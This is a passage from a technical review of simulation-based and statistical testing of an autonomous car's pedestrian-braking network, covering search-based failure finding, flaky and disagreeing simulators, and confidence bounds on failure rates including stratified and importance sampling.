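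2. The method groups the most dangerous scenarios found so far into clusters, fits a separate model to each cluster, and runs the best candidate from each.

The simulator's results then become training data for the next round. Running the candidates on which the models disagree may reveal no failures, but it improves the predictions where they are weakest. In more than 300 hours of experiments, with the same time allowed for each method, SAMOTA found violations significantly faster and more effectively than random search and two many-objective algorithms without surrogates.

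Testers can also save time by reusing runs that nearly failed. Foresee, a tool presented in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025), searches collision-free drives for moments when a small change in a road user's speed or direction could have caused a collision. It then reruns only those few seconds with changes, such as a different vehicle model or steering angle. Foresee found 38% more failures than an earlier failure predictor and 2.3 times as many as picking the moments at random. For comparison, Naziri and Stocco note that an earlier search tool, DriveFuzz, exposed 19 violations in six hours, and that another, AV-Fuzzer, found 50 failures in 1,000 simulations.

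*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) proposed combining simulators that need little computation with ones that need more. One of its test cases resembles the example car's task. Autoware Mini, an open-source driving system that detects obstacles with a laser scanner instead of a camera, must brake for a pedestrian who crosses a straight road. The search varies the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian sets off. A run fails if the car gets within a metre of the pedestrian while still moving.

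The slower simulator, CARLA, models the scanner's readings and the forces on the car. The faster one gives the system the true positions of obstacles and uses simple equations of motion. Before the search, Sorokin and colleagues ran several hundred scenarios in both kinds of simulator and trained a classifier to predict from each scenario's parameters whether the two would agree on pass or fail. During the search, SimFusion uses the faster simulator when the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and the slower one otherwise.

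The table gives averages over six searches. Every failure counted is one that the costly simulator confirmed.

| Test case and time per search | Cheap simulator only | Costly simulator only | Surrogate model | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing pedestrian, 3 hours | 17 failures in 663 tests | 76 in 360 | 164 in 310 | 247 in 410 |
| Car cutting in, 2.5 hours | 0 in 613 | 129 in 320 | 88 in 825 | 177 in 305 |
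| Highway lane change, 6 hours | 6 in 273 | 16 in 70 | 37 in 267 | 44 in 118 |

Compared with using the compute-intensive simulator alone, adding the surrogate model found twice as many failures in the crossing-pedestrian scenario but a third fewer when a car cut in. Surrogates therefore help only where they predict well, which a tester can't know in advance.

Sorokin and colleagues attribute SimFusion's gains to the classifier, but most of the gain seems to come simply from mixing simulators. In their own check, SimFusion's advantage over choosing between the simulators at random was 17% with Autoware Mini and 22% on the highway. This implies that a random mix would have found about 36 highway failures per search, more than twice as many as the compute-intensive simulator alone. The experiments don't establish why mixing helps so much.

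SimFusion also misses failures. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the faster simulator and reran them in the slower one, where 20% of the pedestrian scenarios and 16% of the highway scenarios failed.

### Changing the scene during the drive

The methods above fix each scenario before the car sets off. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022) presents MORLOT, which keeps changing the surroundings as the car drives. A test can be a sequence of up to 2,500 changes, too long for a surrogate model to predict accurately. MORLOT instead uses reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. It targets whichever unviolated requirement is closest to being violated, and the reward rises as the car gets closer to violating it. For the example car, MORLOT could learn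 to make the pedestrian stop or turn back just after the function has judged the path clear. MORLOT detected significantly more violations than random search and many-objective search.

A sequence of 2,500 hostile changes may describe a pedestrian whom nobody will ever meet. Adaptive stress testing deals with this by looking for the most likely path to a failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem formally:

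maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E

Here s₀ to sₜ are the successive states of the simulation, a₀ to aₜ are the changes in the surroundings, and E is the set of failure states, such as collisions. The simulator must reset, advance by one step, and return the probability of that step and whether a failure occurred. The function under test remains a black box. A reinforcement learning algorithm receives a reward based on how likely each step is and whether the run ends in failure.

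Suppose the pedestrian's speed varies from second to second around its mean, following a normal distribution. A deviation of z standard deviations then has a probability density proportional to e^(−z²/2). One path to a collision needs a single deviation of three standard deviations, which contributes a factor of e^(−4.5), or 0.011. Another needs three successive deviations of one standard deviation, for a combined factor of e^(−1.5), or 0.22. The second path is 20 times as likely, so the developers should look at it first. This ranking depends on the tester's model of how pedestrians move, and a poor model can put the wrong path first.

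Lee and Mengshoel (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied the method to a prototype system that warns aircraft of impending collisions, and searched for the most likely ways a near miss could occur. They also describe a version that looks for failures in one system that don't occur in another, which would suit testing a retrained network against its previous version. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, found more failures, and more likely ones, than their baseline methods did in software that predicts an aircraft's path.

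### When the same test gives different answers

Search algorithms usually run each scenario once and rely on the result. Repeated runs may differ even with a fixed random seed, and *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrent processes among the causes. Engineers call a test flaky if repeated runs can give different verdicts. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues found that one-third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially flaky.

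Other studies report less flakiness. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports 1% to 5%, depending on the definition of a failure, and Sorokin and colleagues noticed no substantial flakiness in preliminary runs. A tester can measure flakiness by running a sample of scenarios ten times each before starting a search.

Searches are especially vulnerable to this noise because they select extreme results. If the smallest distance varies by a metre from run to run, the top-ranked scenarios are there partly by luck, and some will look harmless when repeated. The tester should therefore rerun every reported failure.

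Discarding failures that don't repeat would be a mistake, though. The 2022 study discarded its flaky tests, which makes sense for building a clean dataset. But a scenario in which the car hits the pedestrian in three runs out of ten is dangerous, and a real car's braking varies too. At that rate, a single rerun would show no collision 70% of the time, while ten reruns would show at least one 97% of the time. Recording "3 of 10" is more useful than recording a pass or a fail.

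### When simulators disagree with each other and with the road

In the SimFusion experiments, the low-compute and high-compute simulators gave the same pass or fail result on 78.5% of the scenarios with Autoware Mini and 62.3% on the highway. Most of these scenarios passed in both simulators. With Autoware Mini, the low-compute simulator reproduced only 11% of the failures found in the high-compute one, and only 6.5% of the failures found in the low-compute simulator also occurred in the high-compute one.

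Two detailed simulators can disagree as well. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes digital siblings, an approach that runs a separate search in each of two simulators and compares maps of the failures. A failure that occurs in both is less likely to be caused by one simulator's physics or graphics, so testers can use agreement to filter the results.

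The filter suits a developer who can investigate only 20 failures and wants to avoid false ones. It is riskier for someone judging safety, because it also discards real failures that only one simulator is detailed enough to reproduce. With the two simulators that SimFusion uses for Autoware Mini, it would discard 89% of the failures found in the more compute-intensive one. A tester can instead use agreement between simulators to decide which failures to investigate first, and keep the rest on the list.

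Agreement between simulators doesn't show that either matches the road. Ul Haq and colleagues paired simulated image sequences with stretches of real video that had similar steering angles. For two of the three networks, the average steering error on simulated and real images differed by less than 2.5° in about 96% of the 92 pairs. For Chauffeur, the third, the difference was that small in only 66% of pairs, and in all the others its error was larger on the simulated images. A search on Chauffeur would therefore report some failures that real images would not cause. The real video showed only sunny weather and the study compared only images, so it provides no evidence about whether simulated tyres grip a wet road as real ones do.

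Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 practitioners and researchers for *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* and identified the gap between simulation and road tests as one of the main unmet needs. For the braking function, the most direct check is to stage some of the simulated failures on a test track with a dummy, beginning with those the developers would find most expensive to fix.

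### Collisions nobody could avoid, and copies of one failure

A search that only minimises distance soon produces scenarios in which the pedestrian steps out too late for any car to stop. In the worked example, a pedestrian who sets off after 3 seconds at 1.2 m/s enters the path when the car is less than 4 metres away. The tester can exclude such cases by calculating the stopping distance. Even with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the car travels 4 metres before it brakes and 12 metres while braking, so the search should accept only scenarios in which the pedestrian enters the path at least 16 metres ahead. Scenario D meets this condition, at 20 metres.

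In more complicated scenes, where other road users also react, a formula may not be available. The tester can then replay each collision using the simulator's true positions instead of the network's output. If the car still hits the pedestrian, the network's errors did not cause the collision, but the result may still be useful to the car's makers, for example by showing that the car drives too fast past parked vans.

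A search also tends to return to a weakness it has already found, because slight variations of a failing scenario usually fail too. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the route-planning software of Baidu's Apollo driving system. Their tool reads the planner's code, so it isn't a black-box method, but its results show the same repetition. In 20,635 tests it found 520 hazardous behaviours, which came down to 156 distinct cases and, after manual analysis, 15 root causes. When the researchers patched four of these causes, the corresponding failures disappeared.

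Failure counts can therefore rank methods wrongly. Sorokin and colleagues grouped all the failures in the crossing-pedestrian case by features such as the car's speed at the closest point. The surrogate method found more than twice as many failures as the compute-intensive simulator alone, but they fell into only 11% of the groups, compared with 60% for that simulator and 94% for SimFusion. Testers comparing tools should group the failures before counting them.

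### What one carmaker uses

For *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) presented 17 published methods to 21 practitioners at a long-established carmaker and asked whether each would work there. Sixteen of the methods generate dangerous scenarios, and eight of those use search. The practitioners considered most of the methods relevant, but few matched what the company already did.

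Subset simulation was the clearest case of a technique in use. It reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare steps, with a sampling method that makes each step more dangerous than the last. It starts from a distribution of real traffic situations, and the company tests against scenarios drawn from real driving. The practitioners also said that Critical-Configuration Testing matched their current efforts. This method calculates the hardest situation a car can still handle, given its braking distance and acceleration, and tests at that limit. Differences between versions of a system show up most clearly near it. The practitioners also rated one genetic algorithm as highly useful for managing a growing library of scenarios, because it fixes unimportant parameters and searches over the rest.

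They were more sceptical of MORLOT. They found its scenarios hard to interpret and thought that a search aimed only at violating requirements could produce unrealistic ones. They saw a reinforcement-learning method that trains a simulated pedestrian to walk into cars as useful for enriching their scenarios, but they were not using it.

Some obstacles had little to do with the quality of the methods. Many of the company's scenarios were recordings of real drives, which engineers can't freely alter, so a search had nothing to vary. Methods that chain several tools together would take a lot of work to fit into the existing test software. The practitioners also wanted a common framework for comparing methods, since every study uses its own simulator, system and scenarios. These findings come from a single company, whose practitioners judged most methods from a presentation without trying them.

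### The share of failures is not a failure rate

In the SimFusion experiments, the same braking system failed in 2.5% of the crossing-pedestrian tests when the search used only the less compute-intensive simulator, in 21% when it used only the more compute-intensive one, and in 60% when it used both. Across the six searches that used only the more compute-intensive simulator, the share ranged from 10% to 39%. These percentages measure how well each search concentrated on dangerous scenarios.

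A tester therefore can't report that the function misses 60% of pedestrians, or compare that figure with the target of 10⁻³ per demand. Nor does a search of 400 runs that finds no failure show that the failure rate is below one in 400, because the failures may lie outside the chosen parameter ranges or in a region that the algorithm abandoned early. Weighting the simulated failures can give a failure rate if the tester knows how likely each scenario was to be tested and how often it occurs in real use, but an evolutionary search doesn't normally provide the probability that a scenario was tested. Without that probability, the tester has to estimate the failure rate from tests drawn at random from the conditions of use.

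## Estimating a failure rate from randomly drawn tests

Suppose the example car's tester draws 3,000 demands at random from the operational profile, and the car brakes in time on all of them. The function may still fail sometimes, since a function that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 would pass all 3,000 tests about three times out of four. The tester therefore reports an upper confidence bound, which is a failure rate high enough that a function with that rate would be unlikely to do this well.

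### When every test passes

If p is the failure rate, the function passes one demand with probability 1 − p. If the demands are independent, it passes n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester chooses a confidence level C, such as 95%, and looks for the n at which a function with failure rate p would pass every test only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Since ln 0.05 is about −3.00, and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, n is about 3 ÷ p. This approximation is known as the rule of three. It also gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3 ÷ n after n passes with no failures. Thirty passes therefore bound the failure rate only at about 10%, close to the exact figure of 9.5%.

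| Failure rate to rule out | Passes needed at 95% confidence | Passes needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 |
| 10⁻³ (the example car's target) | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate by a factor of ten takes ten times as many tests, but raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more.

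*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from IEC 61508 that gives the same figures in rounded form. At 95% confidence, the table lists 3,000 failure-free demands for integrity level 2, 30,000 for level 3 and 300,000 for level 4. These figures correspond to the strict end of each level's range, so a function must show a failure rate of 10⁻³ to qualify for level 2, although the level covers rates up to 10⁻².

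As Zhao and colleagues explain, a 95% confidence level means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the tester would have had at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound. Calculating that probability requires a Bayesian method, which starts from what the assessor believed before the tests.

### When some tests fail

One miss in 3,000 tests doesn't prove that the function exceeds its target. The tester now asks how high the rate would have to be for one miss or fewer to be surprising. Let m be the expected number of misses, n × p. For small p, the probability of no misses is e⁻ᵐ and the probability of exactly one is m × e⁻ᵐ. Setting their sum to 5% gives

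e⁻ᵐ × (1 + m) = 0.05

and so m = 4.74. The bound is then 4.74 ÷ n, where a clean run would have given 3.00 ÷ n. Each further miss adds another term to the sum.

| Misses | Factor at 95% confidence | Bound after 3,000 tests | Tests needed to show 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.10% | 2,995 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 0.16% | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 0.21% | about 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 0.26% | about 7,750 |

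A good function can also fail if there are too few tests. If its true failure rate is 5 × 10⁻⁴, half the target, it has only a 22% chance of passing 2,995 tests without a miss. For a true rate of about half the limit, Wiesbrock recommends choosing the number of tests so that accepting a bad function and rejecting a good one are both unlikely. For the example car, about 19,500 tests, allowing up to 12 misses, would keep the 95% confidence and give such a function about an 80% chance of passing.

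The tester has to fix the number of tests and the allowed misses in advance. Suppose they plan 2,995 tests with no misses allowed, see one miss, and continue to 4,740 in the hope of seeing no more. A function that fails at exactly 10⁻³ then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%, and more extensions raise it further.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) decides when to stop testing by using statistical methods that remain valid however often the tester looks at the results. Testing continues until the chance that the next input will reveal a new kind of failure is below a chosen threshold. This chance can be low even when the failure rate is high. A detector that constantly misses people in fog, and fails in no other way, would soon have no unseen kinds of failure left, but it would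 keep missing people in fog.

An estimate without a bound can mislead in either direction. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the example of an estimated failure rate of 0.003 and a limit of 0.001, where the estimate could come from 3 failures in 1,000 tests or 300 in 100,000. A function that exactly meets the limit would fail three or more times in 1,000 tests about 8% of the time, but would practically never fail 300 or more times in 100,000. The smaller test therefore leaves real doubt about whether the function exceeds the limit.

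### A stop-sign detector with 100,000 images

Kläs and colleagues apply the same reasoning with a larger sample and a much higher confidence level. Their stop-sign detector may miss a sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases, and they want 99.99% confidence that it meets this limit. All 100,000 test images contain a stop sign, because a sign can't be missed in an image without one.

A detector exactly at the limit would miss 200 signs on average, with a standard deviation of about 14. Kläs and colleagues calculate that a detector must miss fewer than 149 to pass, which is about three and a half standard deviations below 200. At 95% confidence, it could miss up to 176. The extra confidence therefore reduces the number of allowed misses by 28, or about a sixth, which is a small burden compared with testing the detector on several times as many images.

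Counting the 0.05% of uses outside the intended conditions as failures lowers the limit for the test from 0.2% to 0.15%, and the allowed misses drop to just over 100. Warnings raise the limit. Suppose the detector marks 85 of about 200 wrong answers, or 42.5%, as doubtful. With so few cases, Kläs and colleagues can claim no more than about 30% at their confidence level, but that still raises the limit from 0.15% to 0.21%.

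### Tests that are not independent

The formula multiplies probabilities, so it requires independent tests, which stored road images rarely provide. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested networks that detect cars in laser scans from KITTI and nuScenes, two public driving datasets. They set limits of 1% or less on the average share of false detections and checked whether a setting that met a limit in one condition, such as clear weather, still met it in another, such as rain.

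The nuScenes data Patel and Jung used contain 6,019 annotated scans, but these come from 150 recordings of about 20 seconds each. Successive scans are half a second apart and show the same cars from almost the same position. At Patel and Jung's confidence level, the zero-failure rule requires at least 368 independent units to support a limit of 1%, and their largest test sample had only about 75 recordings. They got a definite answer in 168 of 240 comparisons when they treated every scan as independent, but in only 5 when they counted recordings, and none of those 5 concerned their target limits.

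*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists reasons why failures cluster. A vehicle can spend a while in conditions where it keeps failing. An early error can corrupt the software's internal state and make later errors more likely. Conditions can also get steadily more difficult, as when an aircraft flies into bad weather.

Their model adds one number to the failure rate: the probability λ that a test fails if the test before it failed. Failures then come in runs with an average length of 1 ÷ (1 − λ). A clean sequence of tests limits how often such runs start, and each run contains several failures, so the bound at 95% confidence becomes roughly

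3 ÷ (n × (1 − λ))

If λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, and 3,000 tests without a failure give an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, the same bound as 300 independent tests.

A sequence without failures provides no information about λ, because there are no failures to cluster. This may explain Salako and Zhao's seemingly paradoxical result that an assessor can sometimes be more confident after a few failures than after none, since isolated failures are evidence that failures don't come in long runs. Salako and Zhao also find that assuming independence is harmless in some cases, so a tester needn't discard every result from related tests. The simplest precaution for the braking function is to count each encounter with a pedestrian once and to draw the encounters from different drives, days and places.

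Daniels and Tudor object more broadly that the formula assumes the same probability of failure in every test, whereas most programs store information between runs. In one of their examples, a program's counter overflows at 65,536, so the program passes 65,535 tests and is certain to fail the next. In another, a program that can't handle 29 February starts on 1 March 2016, runs for 35,040 hours without a failure, and then fails on 29 February 2020.

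They concede that the assumption may hold for simple software that stores nothing. A frozen network that classifies one image at a time also stores nothing, though it is far from simple. But the tracker between the network and the brakes stores earlier detections, so a simulator that restarts the software before every demand would never reveal an error that builds up over a six-hour drive. The tester should start some demands late in long simulated drives.

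### Verdicts that miss failures

Suppose the test oracle overlooks a share b of all failures and records them as passes. The tester then sees failures at a rate of p × (1 − b), and a clean run bounds only this visible rate. Dividing by 1 − b gives the bound on the true rate:

3 ÷ (n × (1 − b))

If the oracle misses one failure in five, the example car needs 3,744 clean tests instead of 2,995 to show a failure rate below 10⁻³. If it misses half, the car needs about 5,990.

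The tester can measure b by giving the oracle demands on which the function is known to have failed. If the oracle flags all 50 such failures, the zero-failure rule gives a 95% upper bound on b of about 6%. The two 95% bounds together guarantee only 90% confidence, because either may be wrong. If the known failures are easier to recognise than those that occur in testing, the estimate of b will be too low.

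Kläs and colleagues handle wrong labels more cautiously. They assume that every wrong label hides a failure, so they add the share of wrong labels to the measured failure rate. In the stop-sign example, a label error rate of 0.1% is half of the 0.2% limit, and the function can pass only with fewer than 64 misses instead of fewer than 149. For the example car, a label error rate of 0.1% would equal the target of 10⁻³, so no number of tests could show that the function meets it. The tester would need better labels before more images could help.

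Simulation avoids human labelling errors and lowers the cost of testing. However, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that once faster computers allow very long simulated tests, confidence in a claim depends more on whether the test equipment and the oracle are trustworthy. If a simulator draws every pedestrian more clearly than a real camera would, ten million failure-free runs are no better evidence of how the network will perform on the road than ten thousand.

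### Using the same tests twice

The formula also assumes that the tests had no influence on the function. Kläs and colleagues require test data that developers did not use to train or optimise the model. A test set can influence the model even if nobody trains on it.

Suppose a supplier produces 20 versions of the network, each with a true failure rate of 10⁻³, and runs every version on the same 2,995 demands. Each version has a 5% chance of passing them all. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one version passes would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Similar versions fail on similar demands, so the actual chance would be lower, but still above 5%. A supplier that reports only a version that passed can't claim 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 10⁻³.

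Fixing the failures and running the same tests again is worse. After enough rounds the network will pass all 2,995 demands, because the developers have used those demands as training examples. Daniels and Tudor compare a program that runs for 10,000 hours without failing with one that fails ten times in 10,000 hours and has each defect repaired. Neither program has a known defect at the end, but Daniels and Tudor expect more to appear in the repaired one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, add that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the way to rule this out seems to be to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

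Test data can also leak into training through near-duplicates. If developers split a recording at random, one image of a pedestrian may end up in the training set and the image taken a tenth of a second later in the test set. The tester should split by recording, keep the acceptance tests away from the developers, and draw new ones for every release. Each release then takes a lot of work because, as Wiesbrock notes, collecting enough labelled data is usually very time-consuming.

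### The wrong mix of conditions

The failure rate depends on the operational profile, so a test result applies only to the mix of conditions the tester drew from. Zhao (2026) warns in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that testing with a different profile can bias the estimate.

The example car's list of conditions does not include snow. Suppose its makers add it, and that snow makes up 1% of demands in the region where they collect their tests. The function misses 5% of pedestrians in snow and one in 10,000 otherwise. Its overall failure rate is

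0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0006

which is below the target of 10⁻³. About 30 of 3,000 random tests will involve snow, and the function will pass all 3,000 about one time in six. The tester would then correctly report that the function meets its target in that region.

Suppose the makers now sell the car in a region where snow makes up 20% of demands. The failure rate there is 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.0001, or about 0.01, ten times the target. The network is the same and every test result was correct. The tester could have noticed the risk from the number of snow tests alone, because 30 passes cannot bound the failure rate in snow any lower than about 9.5%.

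### Testing each condition separately

In stratified testing, the tester divides the demands into groups, called strata, draws a chosen number at random within each group, and estimates a failure rate for each. The overall rate is the sum of these rates, each multiplied by its group's share of real demands:

p = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + …

If the miss rate is 0.05 in snow and about 0.0001 in other weather, a tester who draws 1,000 demands in snow and 4,000 in other weather would expect about 50 misses in snow, compared with one or two misses in 3,000 purely random tests. The problem would be obvious, and the tester could use the two rates to estimate the overall rate in other regions. It is 0.0006 where snow makes up 1% of demands and 0.01 where it makes up 20%.

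Suppose instead that the function handles snow well and passes every test. The tester adds the bounds for the two groups. If each bound has 97.5% confidence, which raises the factor from 3.00 to 3.69, then both bounds hold at once with at least 95% confidence.

| Test plan, all tests passed | Bound if snow is 1% of demands | Bound if snow is 20% of demands |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 random demands, about 30 in snow | 0.0010 | 0.024 |
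| 1,000 in snow, 4,000 in other weather | 0.00095 | 0.0015 |
| 3,688 in snow, 3,688 in other weather | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

The first plan has the fewest tests, but its result is of little use in snowy regions. The last has more than twice as many, and its bound holds for any share of snow because each group meets the target on its own. Patel and Jung make the same point about their laser-scan detectors. A bound that holds in every condition also holds for every mix, provided that demands within each condition are distributed in use as they were in the tests. Tests in light snowfall, for example, give no evidence about the failure rate in a blizzard.

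The number of tests needed grows with the number of groups. The example car has 1,296 feasible combinations of conditions, and running 3,000 tests for each would take almost four million. Testers can usually cover only a few groups, so they choose ones that they expect to have different failure rates or whose shares of demands will vary between regions. They also have to estimate those shares. If snow might make up anything from 1% to 5% of demands, the tester should calculate the bound for the least favourable share.

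*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* describes a similar split for conventional programs, in which a region of inputs may need no sampling if analysis of the code can establish how the program behaves there. A black-box tester has to sample every region. As late as 2021, Dong, Huang and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that explicitly used the operational profile to test learned components, one of which proposed a form of stratified sampling (*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*).

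### One failure in a billion hours

For a function that acts continuously, the tester counts hours of operation instead of demands. At 95% confidence, a run without failures must last 3.00 divided by the permitted failure rate per hour. For the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, this is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would need about 340 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 with a different argument. They considered an observer with no prior knowledge of the software, who has seen it run for t hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the probability that it runs for another s hours without failing is t ÷ (t + s). The chance of another t failure-free hours is therefore one in two, so an observer who wants an even chance of a billion more must already have seen a billion.

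Developers could try to show a lower failure rate by fixing each fault as they find it and extrapolating the improvement. In data from a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 in the same units. The frequent faults appeared first, and each later repair helped less. A good record with earlier products is also weak evidence. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer with no other knowledge should put the chance of an eleventh success at 11 in 12, which is far short of near-certainty.

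In the same year, Butler and Finelli made this argument about flight-control software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than a million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

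Redundancy can lower a system's estimated failure rate, but the estimate depends on the versions failing independently. Suppose three separately written versions of a program vote on each answer, and each version fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, at least two fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. However, testing for independence can also take impractically long. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million, a century of testing will most likely show no joint failure. An engineer might then assume independence and calculate a joint rate 1,000 times too low. In the best-known experiment on this question, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

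Two pedestrian detectors from different suppliers may also fail together. Pairing the camera with a radar is more promising because the two sensors respond to different signals, but the tester would still have to measure how often both fail at once.

Butler and Finelli describe one exception. If a system receives inputs rarely and each test takes much less time than the wait between inputs, testers can compress centuries of operation into a feasible test. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing their one-in-a-billion system would take over a million years if it receives ten inputs a second in operation, but 16 days if it receives one a month. They doubted this would help in practice, since systems that receive inputs rarely usually also take longer to process each one.

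The braking function faces one demand in 10,000 hours of driving, so 2,995 real demands would take about 30 million hours, but a simulator that needs a minute per demand can run them in 50 hours. Ghost braking can happen at any moment, so a test for it has to include ordinary driving. At a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour, the test would have to cover 300 million hours, or 34,000 years, without a failure. Testers can speed up the simulation or look for situations that provoke ghost braking, but they can leave out empty roads only if they already know that the network never brakes there.

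### Replies to the 1993 arguments

Daniels and Tudor accept that testing can't demonstrate such rates, but they dispute the conclusion that critical software therefore goes into service without adequate assurance. Aviation relies on development assurance under its software standard, DO-178. They cite 27,012 commercial jets in service and nearly 30 years of experience with the versions of the standard published since 1992. In that time, investigators have not attributed the loss of any aircraft in passenger service to software that was developed to the standard but failed to implement its requirements.

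This is a substantial record. If each jet flew 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would accumulate a billion hours in about 12 years. But the record comes from operation, and Littlewood and Strigini had written that a product's reliability would become known only after "a very great deal of operational use". Passengers on the early flights relied on software whose failure rate nobody had demonstrated.

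The record also leaves out software that correctly followed a dangerous requirement. Daniels and Tudor themselves cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which the software pushed the nose down after a sensor failure, as specified. They conclude that the industry should concentrate on better requirements, and they recommend formal methods, which check mathematically that a program meets its specification. This advice is hard to apply to a pedestrian detector, which has no such specification. The aviation record depends on distinguishing a wrong requirement from a wrong implementation, and that distinction largely disappears without a specification.

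Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article answers two groups of critics. Some respected practitioners rejected failure probabilities for software as a waste of resources that encouraged self-delusion. Others used the 1993 argument to defend the existing standard, reasoning that regulators are right not to ask for 10⁻⁹ if nobody can demonstrate it. Littlewood and Strigini reply that a disagreement over which practices make accidents rarer is a disagreement about probabilities. They add that a calculation is useful even if it shows little ground for confidence in a system before it enters service.

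They also point out that the 1993 paper set no fixed limit on the failure rate anyone can demonstrate, though many readers thought it did, often putting it at 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. The limit depends on the system, the evidence available and the money for testing. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter, from a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand for the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station to 10⁻⁹ for the one proposed for a newer reactor design, the UK EPR.

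One solution they had suggested in 1993 was to design the surrounding system so that it never needs such a low failure rate from its software. They cited British nuclear guidance that barred engineers from assuming a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, however good it seemed, and required separate safety mechanisms to provide the rest of the protection. A tester can demonstrate 10⁻⁴ with 29,956 failure-free demands, which a simulator running one per minute would complete in about three weeks.

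## Reducing the number of tests with weighted sampling and prior evidence

Suppose the makers of the example car want to sell a driverless version. No driver could brake if the system missed a pedestrian, so they lower the target from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ failures per demand. By the zero-failure rule, they need about three million clean tests, which would take almost six years on one simulator at a minute per demand. Testers need far fewer if they concentrate on dangerous conditions, learn from near misses or count evidence from before the tests. Each method replaces the missing tests with an assumption, and testers need a way to detect if that assumption is false.

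### Testing dangerous conditions more often

Suppose the function fails only when another car cuts in and briefly hides the pedestrian. Such a cut-in occurs in one demand in 1,000, and the function fails in one in 1,000 of those, so its failure rate is 10⁻⁶ per demand.

If a tester draws n demands at random and the failure rate is μ, the standard error of the estimated rate, as a share of μ, is about 1 ÷ √(nμ). A standard error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, which takes about 10⁸ tests if μ is 10⁻⁶.

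Importance sampling produces 100 failures from far fewer tests. The tester draws demands from a different distribution, in which dangerous ones are common, and then corrects for this with weights:

estimate = (1 ÷ n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ), where w(x) = P(x) ÷ q(x)

Here xᵢ is the i-th demand tested, and f is 1 if the function failed on it and 0 if it passed. P(x) is the probability of demand x in real use, and q(x) is the probability that the tester draws it.

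Suppose the tester makes half the tests cut-ins. Each cut-in then has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002, and every other test has a weight of 0.999 ÷ 0.5 = 1.998. Out of 200,000 tests, 100,000 are cut-ins and about 100 of those fail, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.002 ÷ 200,000 = 10⁻⁶. The standard error is again about 10% of the estimate, with one five-hundredth as many tests.

With only two groups of demands, this is the same calculation as stratified testing. The weighted formula also works when there are no natural groups, for example when every combination of a pedestrian's speed and start time has its own probability.

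The ideal q would draw only failing demands, in proportion to how often they occur in use, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) explains. A tester who knew that distribution would not need to test, so every real q is partly a guess about where the failures are. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that producing more failures does not by itself improve the estimate.

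### Failures outside the suspected conditions

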